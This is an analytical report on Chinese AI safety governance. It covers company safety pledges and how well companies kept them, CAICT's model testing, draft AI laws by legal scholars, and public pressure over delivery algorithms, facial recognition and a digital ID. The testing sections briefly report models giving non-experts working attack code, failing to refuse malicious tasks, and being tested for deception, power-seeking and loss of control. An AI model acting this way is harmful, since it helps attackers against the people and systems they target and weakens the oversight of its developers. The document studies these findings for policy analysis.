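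Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to help the economy and wanted to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. Chinese companies may also expect the state to decide when they must stop. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for deferring to government guidance, calling this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Waiting for the state would be more defensible if an agency had published the limits at which it would step in.

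The stopping clause has not proved very strong abroad either. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, and some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. These companies had at least published their promises, so outsiders could criticize the changes.

### The July 2025 reissue

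CAICT asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. By 18 July, when AIIA published a digest, 22 companies had signed and 18 had disclosed something, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a law firm's newsletter. AIIA sorted 43 "typical practices" under the six commitments. The 18 companies made 108 commitments in total, so 43 practices could illustrate at most 40 percent of them if each practice concerned only one. The digest is a selection of good examples rather than an audit, though it may help companies copy each other's methods.

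Eight days later, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT presented a revised text at WAIC with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and CCID, all members of CnAISDA. CAICT published it as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and the sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios". It omits the companies' 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in AI systems with physical bodies, such as robots. It still has no thresholds or stopping clause.

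DeepSeek's absence from this second round, which AI Frontiers called conspicuous, is weak evidence that it had turned against the pledge. The published text lists no signatories. CnAISDA's members launched it in their own name, and CAICT said it would work with the "signing companies" to carry out the pledge. The institutes may not have asked companies to sign again.

AIIA returned to agents in early February 2026, when 13 companies signed separate commitments on agent safety. This was before the spread of OpenClaw made the subject urgent for regulators.

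### Compliance up to mid-2026

AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, although it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. In a November 2025 comparison, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.AI's safety framework as published, with implementation in progress. But in July 2026 the institute reported that Z.AI had no published framework. The earlier entry may have relied on the company's own account or on a looser definition of a framework. The 2026 finding is probably more reliable, because it comes from a fuller review and agrees with AI Frontiers. If it is correct, Z.AI was still in breach of its commitment more than a year after the deadline.

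For the 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- overall, and DeepSeek got an F. Companies outside China also did poorly. The best grade was Anthropic's C+, and the American company xAI and the French company Mistral both failed. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. Z.AI and Alibaba did better on current harms, where each got a C-, ahead of Meta. One would expect this pattern if companies mainly follow their regulators, since Chinese rules have been strict about harmful content but have contained little about testing for catastrophic abilities.

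DeepSeek also seems to have neglected the domestic AIIA commitments, which require red-teaming before every release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it in December 2025. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, but it would still have fallen short on disclosure.

### What developers did later in 2026

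Published safety work had been rare for years. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases, presumably Chinese ones, between 2021 and September 2026. Only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Thorbecke then describes a rapid change in the autumn:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
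- DeepSeek hired outside testers to find out whether people could lose control of V4 Pro.
- Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Z.AI began its staged release of GLM-5.3 in the summer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the model had found security flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Because of this risk, Z.AI held back the weights and offered to let maintainers of open-source projects scan their code with a GLM model. The delay gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. Z.AI admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, so the benefit of the delay depended on how many flaws defenders repaired before then.

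This is closer to the spirit of the Seoul commitments than anything Z.AI had done before. The company waited before publishing the weights, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell which test result would have led it to keep them private for good.

These changes are difficult to attribute to the pledges. ByteDance's cloud business promised in December 2024 to maintain a specialised safety team, but Concordia AI reported ByteDance's new safety department only in October 2026, almost two years later. Moonshot, whose cyber safeguards are among the clearest changes, was not an original signatory.

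Fear of regulation explains the timing better. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, found in August that officials were moving towards a system in which developers could release basic models freely, but frontier models would face a security review and the most sensitive would stay inside China. A company that expects such a review has good reason to show it can restrain itself. Some of the restraint may also be commercial, because anyone can run an open model without paying Alibaba, which can charge for access to a closed one.

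Foreign governments had also begun to publicly test Chinese models. A joint American and British evaluation put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind the best American models, according to Lawfare. The pledges may still have made some difference, for example by giving safety staff a document to cite when arguing with their managers, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

### How CAICT tests models

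CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and runs tests with AIIA's help. Companies can register their products for each round. CAICT scheduled the first round of 2026 for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The products include coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms on which developers build large models. One test measures how much of its programming an AI system does without human help.

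A certificate shows that the company chose to enter a particular test and presumably did well enough to satisfy CAICT. A company that expects a bad result can stay away. The certificate is not a licence to offer a model to the public, and it gives no information about dangers outside that test. A certificate for a safe smartphone assistant, for instance, would be no reason to trust the same company's coding model with a power station's software.

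CAICT's 2024 benchmark included tests for a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, as Ding notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The May 2025 update covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up, and all 15 tested models did so more than 10 percent of the time.

The coding tests of July 2025 were more revealing. CAICT examined 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. It checked whether they wrote faulty code and whether they would help an attacker. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the safest grade. The detailed results, which Concordia AI summarised, were worse than "medium" suggests:

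- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts when they described what they wanted in words.
- Of the outputs in that test, 9.5 percent could do real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attempts to trick them.
- When testers asked them to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7 percent of the time.

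CAICT did not reveal which model got which rating. Only four models were in the two safer grades, so at least five of Alibaba's nine were medium or high risk. Outsiders can't tell from these totals who made the two worst models, although CAICT presumably knows and could tell the ministry.

### Loss of control as a lower priority

CAICT published the full coding results in November 2025 with a 58-page report on AI safety. In the report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the relevant technology. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they are common, even though they do less damage.

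The method is reasonable for deciding what a regulator should do in the near term. It works less well for irreversible disasters, because safeguards may take years to develop and the technology will have matured by the time people need them. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although Yu, its president, had warned about them at WAIC four months earlier.

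Eleven weeks after the report, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark. The new version covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, and includes tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. CAICT may have added tests without changing its mind, since adding a test takes fairly little effort and helps prepare for an unlikely event. Concordia AI also noted that the test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. The first results were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

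### Competition for independent testers, or a way in

CAICT has advantages that no private tester can match. It belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry, helps run the alliance that its customers join, and has a vice-chair's seat on TC260's AI safety working group. A company that wants to impress officials will probably prefer a CAICT certificate to one from an organisation those officials have never heard of. According to Concordia AI, CAICT said in spring 2026 that it would explore setting up a service centre for AI ethics reviews. CAICT could then take work that an independent group might have sold to companies.

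CAICT can persuade companies to use methods that they might ignore if an outsider proposed them. It got 18 developers to describe their safety practices, and its 2026 benchmark covers subjects that Concordia AI's monitoring platform and the Shanghai laboratory had already tested. CAICT's 2024 benchmark had included questions about power-seeking, so the 2026 version partly restored an earlier interest, and the overlap doesn't show that CAICT took these subjects from the other two. A method for measuring deception, for example, would probably be used more widely if CAICT adopted it than if its inventors only published it.

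Access to models probably determines how much testing other organisations can do. Anyone with enough computing power can test open-weight models, and a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading ones in 2026. It found that the basic abilities behind loss of control were already present and measurable. The developer of a closed model chooses who can inspect it, so Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest model closed may improve security but make independent testing harder. Tencent and DeepSeek did bring in third-party testers, which suggests that CAICT has no monopoly on testing, though much depends on whether those testers were private or belonged to the state.

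Testers differ most clearly in what they publish about named companies. Concordia AI ranks developers by name and has criticised Tencent's models. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F. Its panel included Zeng Yi, who heads a state-affiliated institute in Beijing, but individual reviewers' grades were confidential. Researchers at Peking University named DeepSeek's R1 when they found that a short question about paths in a tree, a structure in computer science, could make it reason endlessly.

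CAICT also occasionally names models. It repeated the Peking University finding, and it reported from a joint test with Ant Group that 6 percent of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. But the same report did not name a Chinese reasoning model whose harmful output rose by 200 percent under attack. CAICT probably withholds names because it needs companies to keep registering for its tests and does not want to embarrass them. A general ban on naming companies cannot be the reason, since CAICT and others have named some. Customers such as hospitals and banks that want to avoid the two high-risk coding models therefore cannot find out from CAICT which ones they are.

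## Draft AI laws written by legal scholars

Since 2023, several groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted national AI laws with definitions, procedures and fines. Such a law would bind every developer, whereas pledges and certificates bind only the companies that accept them. None of the drafts is official, and China still had no general AI law in November 2026. Some of their ideas resemble later rules, but there is no published evidence that officials took any provision from the drafts.

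### Who wrote them

In May 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Concordia AI credits this announcement with prompting the scholars' efforts.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, published version 1.0 of its Model AI Law in August 2023. The team's leader, Zhou Hui, is deputy director of a research office on internet law at the academy's Institute of Law. Concordia AI organised the English translation, which DigiChina published as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

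The rival text came out in March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven drafters under Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. Six teach at universities. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at CAICT, which gave the group a link to MIIT.

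All the drafters therefore work for state-affiliated bodies, but they don't speak for the state, and the two groups disagree on basic questions.

### Where the two drafts disagree

The Model Law centers on a *negative list* of AI products and services that nobody may develop or offer without a permit. A new National AI Office would write the list, based on how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society and how much harm it could do if someone attacked or misused it. Providers of everything else would only have to file information with the authorities.

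Zhang and her colleagues created a category of "critical AI" instead. It covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that seriously affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which others build products) above a certain size or scale of use. Developers and providers would have to assess the risks every year and prepare an emergency plan, and providers would also have to register. They would need a licence only if another law required one.

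| | Model Law 1.0 (August 2023) | Scholars' draft (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing departments, with a coordination mechanism |
| Riskiest AI | Permit before development or release | Registration and yearly risk assessment |
| Liability for harm | Developers and providers that breach their duties must prove they were not at fault | The provider must prove this only for critical AI |
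| Open-source AI | No exemption | Free and open-source AI falls outside the law |
| Advanced AI | Foundation model developers set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders | Developers of general AI align it with human values, test it regularly and report the results |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4 percent of annual revenue | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover |

Under the Model Law, a company that wants to build an AI system to run part of a power grid, for example, would have to apply before starting development if the system is on the negative list. The office would have ten working days to check the papers and normally 45 days to decide. The company's chief executive would have to be a Chinese citizen, and people would have to be able to take over from the system at any time. Under the 2024 draft, the company could start without a general licence and would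 register once officials told it the system was critical.

The Model Law is more lenient than present practice in some cases. Developers of public chatbots already have to register under the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI, and regulators test the model before release. Concordia AI compares this process to a licensing regime and counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Under the Model Law, a provider could launch a chatbot that was not on the negative list and file the papers up to ten working days later. The law would be stricter for AI on the list, because the permit would also cover research and development.

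The 2024 draft by Zhang and colleagues excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law, so a developer could apparently avoid the duties for critical and general AI by releasing its model as free and open-source. The exemption could therefore cover some of the models that most need testing.

Zhang later proposed a narrower exemption in a May 2025 essay with He Jiaxin, which Concordia AI summarised. The exemption would apply only to non-profit releases, so a company that earns money from its open model might not qualify. As well as publishing the weights, developers would have to describe their data, assess the risks, build in safeguards and repair flaws that users report. These conditions are a clear improvement, although repairs would not reach every copy.

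Zhou's group also revised its draft, publishing version 3.0 in March 2025. It kept the licensing system and added a definition of open-source AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. It would let developers of open-source models train on copyrighted material from the internet unless the creators opted out. It would also protect whistleblowers, such as an employee who reports that managers falsified a safety assessment.

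Both drafts would give independent groups little new power. Under both, prosecutors, legally established consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the regulator could sue in the public interest when AI harms many people. A private safety organisation could sue in this way only if the regulator chose it.

### The official response

In May 2024, the State Council's annual plan again listed an AI law as under preparation for submission to the legislature. According to Concordia AI, an official of the legislature indicated two months later that lawmaking on AI would be gradual and rely on existing rules and small new laws.

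The 2025 plan dropped the draft law and promised only to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang argued in two newspaper essays that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. She expected officials to add AI provisions to laws already under revision, issue small regulations quickly, and eventually write a comprehensive law. This interpretation is generous, and Zhang had a stake in it because her own draft had just lost its most obvious use, but later events have mostly supported her.

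The Cybersecurity Law came first. On 23 October 2025, MLex's *China's top legislature plans AI safety framework in overhaul of Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reported that lawmakers would add an AI provision to a revision about to have its second reading. They adopted the revised law five days later, so outsiders had little time to comment on the clause. In the new Article 20, the state promises to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in a chapter on what the state will support, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it created no new obligations for developers.

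Zhang's other example was the Road Traffic Safety Law, which she thought could deal with assisted driving. Lawmakers began reviewing revisions to that law in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The idea of a general AI law returned in 2026, when the State Council promised in May to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI. The legislature's plan for the same year was more cautious. Under it, the responsible bodies would research and draft legislation, but it set no date for any review. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) covers both plans. In the summer an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, also promised faster work on an AI law, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported.

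### The drafts of October 2026

With the law back on the agenda, scholars started drafting again. In October 2026, Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published version 1.0 of their own expert draft. Scholars interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it sets out specific rights for users and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. Concordia AI also covered expert draft laws in its newsletter that month.

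The Zhejiang group presents a general law as a way to simplify regulation. That argument may appeal to economic officials more than Zhou's, which rests largely on preventing harm. In an essay that Concordia AI described in late 2025, Zhou rejected developing AI first and regulating it later. Zhou also wanted the State Council to be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions, because future superintelligent systems could threaten human survival.

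In the latest known official step, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said on 3 November that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to Caixin. The government has not published a draft, so it is too early to compare its plans with the scholars' texts.

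### Provisions that reappeared

Labelling is the closest match in wording. The 2024 draft would have required invisible identifiers in AI-generated content, and visible ones where the public might be misled. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) explains that the labelling rules in force since September 2025 require both kinds, with the invisible one in the file's metadata. But in 2023 the Model Law had already referred to national rules on marking synthetic content, so the scholars and the regulators were probably both building on those rules.

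Ethics review shows a similar pattern. Version 3.0 of the Model Law would require public-sector organisations that work on AI to set up ethics reviews, and it encouraged outside committees for small companies that lack their own. Five months later, the government published draft measures requiring companies, universities and others to set up or outsource such committees. It issued the final version in April 2026, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The timing is consistent with the Model Law having influenced the measures, but they cite an earlier official policy on the ethics of science and technology, and the 2023 Model Law already included ethics review under national rules.

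On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, explained in CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that developers and providers are liable only if they are at fault, and that open-source developers can escape liability because they give their work away and cannot control what others do with it. The 2024 draft had a similar open-source exemption and, like the opinion, was less strict about ordinary AI than the Model Law. But the judges could easily have arrived at both rules without the draft, since fault is the usual basis of liability in China's Civil Code and the EU's AI Act also exempts some open-source AI.

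Local governments are trying out related ideas. Hangzhou's draft AI regulation of August 2026, written by the city's development and reform commission, has a chapter on open source, a mechanism to exempt open-source data from liability, and more room to train models on copyrighted material (Huang, 2026, *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*). Scholars had proposed wider use of copyrighted data in both national drafts, but a city that wants to attract AI companies has its own reasons to make training data easier to use. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes such local laws as a way to prepare for national rules, so Hangzhou's draft may eventually influence those rules more than the scholars' drafts do.

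No testimony or drafting record connects the rule to the scholars in any of these cases. Their access to policymakers is better documented. Zhou and Zhang wrote an article in *Science* with several others, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Concordia AI describes the group as advisers on AI policy. The article called for simpler rules, perhaps in a single AI law, and for more caution about releasing frontier models openly. The scholars' drafts also gave Chinese lawyers and foreign readers a specific text to debate while the government had published no draft of its own.

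The boldest proposals have had the least success. China has not set up a National AI Office or adopted Zhou's suggested power to suspend dangerous AI.

### Why there is still no general law

Officials' stated preference for narrow rules is the best-documented explanation. The legislature signaled this preference in 2024 and acted on it when it revised the Cybersecurity Law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the same CASS institute as Zhou, defended the approach in Legal Daily, arguing that uses of AI differ so much that a general law could end up as empty principles, and that court cases and local experiments would provide experience for a unified law later. Zhou, by contrast, argues that the present rules are badly coordinated and leave it unclear who is responsible, but accepts that Chinese lawyers have not agreed on the need for a general law now.

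The State Council promised a general law in 2023 and 2024 and then withdrew it. Economic worries explain this change better than a preference for narrow rules does. Sheehan linked the delay to China's economic troubles. Angela Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, had already described China's AI regulation as lenient and warned that the delay in regulating could lead to accidents or even disasters. Shen recalled that the most disputed issue in drafting the court's opinion was whether rules would hold back technology and industry.

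But the desire for growth can also be a reason to pass an AI law. The Carnegie Endowment observed that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China's leaders became more confident and promised both to improve AI laws and to spread the technology. A law that removed duplicate procedures would help companies, which may be why the economic planners at the NDRC have become the most visible supporters of such a law.

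Rivalry between agencies is another plausible obstacle to a general AI law, but it is harder to prove. A National AI Office would take power from the CAC and MIIT, and the two scholarly drafts disagree on whether to create one. In *Legal Daily*, Dai Xin of Peking University said that the law should settle which body decides what. The divided authority that Asia Society described would make a general law difficult to write, but no agency is publicly known to have blocked one. Officials may prefer narrow rules partly because such rules let each ministry keep its own powers. An official draft would offer a better test of this explanation because it would have to name the regulator.

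## Journalists, litigants and critics: what public pressure has changed

Journalists, litigants and outspoken academics can press for changes in how China uses AI without a ministry's invitation. A 2020 magazine report on delivery riders led to a provision in a binding rule, which is more than the scholars' draft laws are known to have achieved. But a law professor who criticised state surveillance lost her posts and her social media account. How critics fared depended largely on whether they blamed a company or the state, and whether they tried to organise.

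### The delivery riders

*Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System" on 8 September 2020 after six months of research. The original post had 3.16 million views on the social network Weibo within about two months, according to Chuang (2020), a left-wing publication that translated the report. *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publishing house but has sometimes tested the limits of censorship. Censors had removed its interview with a coronavirus whistleblower earlier that year, according to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022).

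Meituan and Ele.me controlled almost 98 percent of the delivery market. The reporters found that riders ran red lights and that the apps often recommended routes against the traffic or straight through walls. The article drew on the work of Chinese sociologists. One of them, Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had argued that because the government was only beginning to regulate platforms, the algorithms were left to follow "the logic of capitalism".

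Both companies responded the next day. Besides its eight extra minutes, Meituan promised Bluetooth helmets so that riders could talk without holding a phone, as Sixth Tone reported. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, and many people complained that it had passed its own problem on to customers. State television's finance channel called for some oversight of the platforms.

In July 2021 seven government bodies, including the market regulator and the CAC, told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to judge riders. They asked platforms to use a "moderate" one with looser time limits and to pay riders at least the minimum wage. The CAC's draft algorithm rule followed a month later. Its provision on workers was vague, but the rule required both companies to describe their dispatch systems in a public registry. According to Meituan's entry, the company calculates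 four possible delivery times and shows the customer the longest. An employee of one of the two companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

The July guidance supports what advisers told Sheehan about the article's influence on the rule, because it addressed several of the article's complaints about the same apps. The campaign against the large technology companies probably helped the article get published, since Sheehan and Du suspect that censors might have found it too inflammatory a few years earlier. They doubt that any official ordered the article.

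Police, however, detained riders who tried to organise strikes independently. Two weeks after the article appeared, China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery workers need a trade union to push for real change* (2020) had argued that riders needed a union. The only legal union did not cover them nationwide, and censors quickly suppressed news of strikes, according to The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*. Riders therefore got somewhat better rules but no organisation that could bargain with Meituan when it next changed its algorithm.

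### Guo Bing and the safari park

Guo Bing, who teaches law at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, bought an annual pass to a Hangzhou safari park in April 2019. The park admitted pass holders by fingerprint. That October it told them they would have to register their faces instead, and Guo sued. He wanted his money back, his data deleted and the park's entry rules declared invalid.

In November 2020 a district court ordered the park to pay him 1,038 yuan and delete his facial data. In April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered it to delete his fingerprint data too. Neither court struck down the entry rules, so the judgment did not directly help other visitors.

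The Supreme People's Court issued general guidance for civil cases on facial recognition on 28 July 2021. Under this guidance, hotels, shops and other businesses can be liable if they scan faces unlawfully. A company that manages a housing estate must offer residents who refuse a face scan another way to enter. These rules gave ordinary people much more than Guo had won for himself.

Guo's influence on the guidance is plausible but hard to prove. Chinese media called his suit the country's first facial-recognition case, and it gave judges a simple example of the problem. But the court had enough other reasons to act. In March 2021 state television had exposed shops that scanned customers' faces without telling them, and the legislature was already working on the Personal Information Protection Law, which it passed that August.

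The guidance also exempts facial recognition in public places when it is used for public security and state rules allow it. A resident can therefore use the guidance to object to a camera at the entrance to an apartment block, but it is of little use against one that the police run in the street.

### The worker replaced by AI

More recently, a Chinese court ruled that a company broke the law by dismissing an employee because AI had taken his job. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang notes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (June 2026) that the case was widely discussed as an example of balancing innovation with labour protection.

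China's Labour Contract Law allows an employer to dismiss a worker with notice if circumstances have changed so much that the contract can no longer be carried out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. A company might argue that the arrival of AI is such a change. If courts generally reject that argument because the company chose to install the software, employers will have to find displaced workers other jobs or pay them compensation.

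The ruling shows that a worker can win such a dispute, but it is not an example of public pressure changing policy. The worker needed no campaign because China already had a law against unfair dismissal. The government has its own reasons to worry about unemployment, so newspapers could discuss the case without much risk.

### Lao Dongyan and the digital ID

Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua, has criticised state surveillance for years. In 2019 she objected to facial recognition in the Beijing subway. In May 2022 censors deleted her post criticising mass surveillance during the pandemic. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reported that two days later she urged the country's highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the privacy risks. That September, a month before a party congress, someone emptied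 her Weibo account, which had more than 400,000 followers. Stella Chen of the *South China Morning Post* could not establish who had done it or why.

Her best-known dispute began on 26 July 2024, when the police ministry and the CAC published a draft scheme for a national digital ID. People would register in a police app with their identity card and a face scan, and receive a number and certificate for logging in to other services. The authorities said this would protect personal data from private companies. Lao wrote on Weibo that the real aim was tighter control over what individuals say online, according to Bloomberg's *China's Proposed Digital ID System Stokes Fears of Overreach* (2024). In another post, which VOA quoted, she compared the IDs to "installing monitors to watch everyone's online behavior".

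Her posts disappeared and Weibo suspended her account. Weibo also blocked searches for terms such as "national Internet ID", according to *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), an analysis by the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* reported that censors deleted critiques by two other professors and that Weibo permanently banned one of them, Huang Yusheng of Tsinghua.

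The censorship was incomplete. During the consultation, Caixin's *Will Certification Be Required to Access the Internet* (2024) published Lao's objections inside China, along with a warning from Zhao Hong of Peking University that state agencies could mishandle data just as companies do. Huang's *New Rules Issued for Online Identity Verification* (2025) reports that the police ministry later said it had received more than 17,000 comments and that differing opinions were normal.

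The final rules, in force since 15 July 2025, make clear that using the ID is voluntary. The July 2024 draft had already made it optional, at least on paper, as CHRD and ARTICLE 19 point out. Freedom House's *Former aid to New York governor arrested, Released journalist detained again* (2024), a bulletin from an American democracy organisation, nevertheless treated an official statement on 27 August 2024 that the ID was voluntary as a concession to overwhelming opposition. Public pressure may have produced a clearer promise, but it did not change the scheme.

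The project's history also suggests that officials had made the main decision long before they asked for comments. The police ministry filed patents for such a system in 2015 and 2016 and put a pilot app online in June 2023, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese media. More than 80 apps began trials within days of the draft's release. By May 2025 people had downloaded the app 16 million times and 6 million had applied for credentials. The group doubts that the ID will stay voluntary, because state television was already giving viewers step-by-step instructions for applying and mentioned only once that applying was optional.

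### Wang: complaint without organisation

Wang accepts that Chinese experts advise the government and that citizens complain online, but does not consider either group an independent source of pressure. In the United States, a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot can find a lawyer, a campaign group and a journalist to help oppose both the company and the government. In China the parent can complain, but most of the organisations that would turn complaints into a campaign are gone. Wang blames this on the suppression of independent NGOs, human rights lawyers and labour activists since Xi came to power in 2012.

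Freedom House describes the same decline, calling Chinese civil society "largely decimated" after a years-long crackdown. Nearly a quarter of journalists detained worldwide were in Chinese jails, according to figures in CECC's *Freedom of Expression* (2024), a report by a US congressional commission. These losses go well beyond the effects of the registration law, which makes it hard to found an independent group but does not account for the jailings.

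Wang thinks AI makes the problem worse. Activists have to find one another, communicate and act together, and surveillance exposes them at each step. Wang therefore distrusts surveys of Chinese opinion. In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Many Chinese users may well like the technology, but they have also read less criticism of it. Censors have removed articles on whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, and others with warnings about declining quality in creative work.

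The riders' complaint did change a rule, which is the obvious objection to Wang's argument. Wang would probably answer that the state sometimes responds to social concerns, but from above and on its own terms. This fits the riders' case fairly well, since the government regulated the platforms and detained the organisers. But Wang does not establish how much Chinese AI policy would differ if independent groups existed, and American groups, which are free to campaign, often lose.

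### Chen and Xu: rules that society wanted

In *State, society, and market*, a 2025 law journal article, Chen and Xu argue that companies and ordinary people help shape China's controls on AI. They object to treating everything China does about AI as a way of keeping the party in power, a view Xuechen Chen has called a "stereotypical narrative", according to Northeastern University (2026). Their evidence comes from laws, standards, company rules and press reports on protecting children and regulating online content.

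China began limiting children's online gaming in 2005 and later extended the idea to short videos and generative AI. Chen and Xu see little benefit to the regime in knowing how long a 12-year-old has used a chatbot, and conclude that the state acted because many people wanted it to. They also point to ByteDance, which in 2021 put users under 14 on its video app Douyin into a "youth mode" that limits them to 40 minutes a day and blocks viewing between 10 pm and 6 am.

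This is a sensible corrective, but the evidence for public demand is thin. Chen and Xu cite two press articles for the claim that parents wanted stricter gaming rules and supported Douyin's limits. One is headlined "Parents help children dodge time limits on online games", and the other describes Douyin's rules as more control under the "pretext" of protecting minors. Either article could still contain evidence of parents' support, but a survey or interviews with officials would have been much more convincing. ByteDance's restrictions are also weak evidence of voluntary action, because in 2020 the legislature had already given technology companies duties to prevent internet addiction.

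The case for company influence is somewhat stronger. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules required providers to prevent all users from becoming addicted, while the final version covered only minors. Companies had an interest in that change, but it is not known whether they asked for it. Tencent, the video company Kuaishou and several universities also helped draft a 2022 standard on AI applications for children. The China Federation of Internet Societies issued the standard. Chen and Xu describe the federation as an NGO, but the CAC supervises it.

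Chen and Xu stress that Chinese content rules also cover non-political material, such as gore, clickbait and hoaxes. In February 2024 a popular video blogger claimed to have found a Chinese pupil's lost homework in a Paris restaurant. Tens of millions of people saw the story before journalists and internet users discovered that the pupil did not exist. The police penalised the blogger, and the major platforms permanently closed accounts that earned an estimated 20 million to 100 million yuan a year. Chen and Xu attribute the bans to public dislike of falsehood and advertisers' wish to avoid it. They may be right, but police punishment of a user also gives platforms a good reason to close the user's account.

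In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) use corporate constitutions and procurement contracts to reach a similar conclusion about companies. They find that the state usually holds only minority stakes in private AI firms, that local governments rely more on subsidies than on orders, and that the firms help shape the rules. But their study is about business, and a company's access to officials does little for a rider or patient whose interests differ from the company's.

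Wang defines participation differently from Chen and Xu. Chen and Xu count people as participating when their wishes, habits or business decisions affect the rules, even if they never organise. Wang counts them only if they can organise and keep up the pressure after the state has said no. Chinese parents who dislike gaming may participate in Chen and Xu's sense but not in Wang's, so both accounts can be right about children's gaming, where the parents and the state want much the same thing.

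These accounts are harder to reconcile when the complaint is against the state. Chen and Xu acknowledge that politically sensitive subjects "deserve separate study", and neither of their two cases includes anyone who opposed a policy the party cared about. Lao opposed one, the digital ID, and her experience supports Wang's account because the state went ahead with it and removed her from the discussion.

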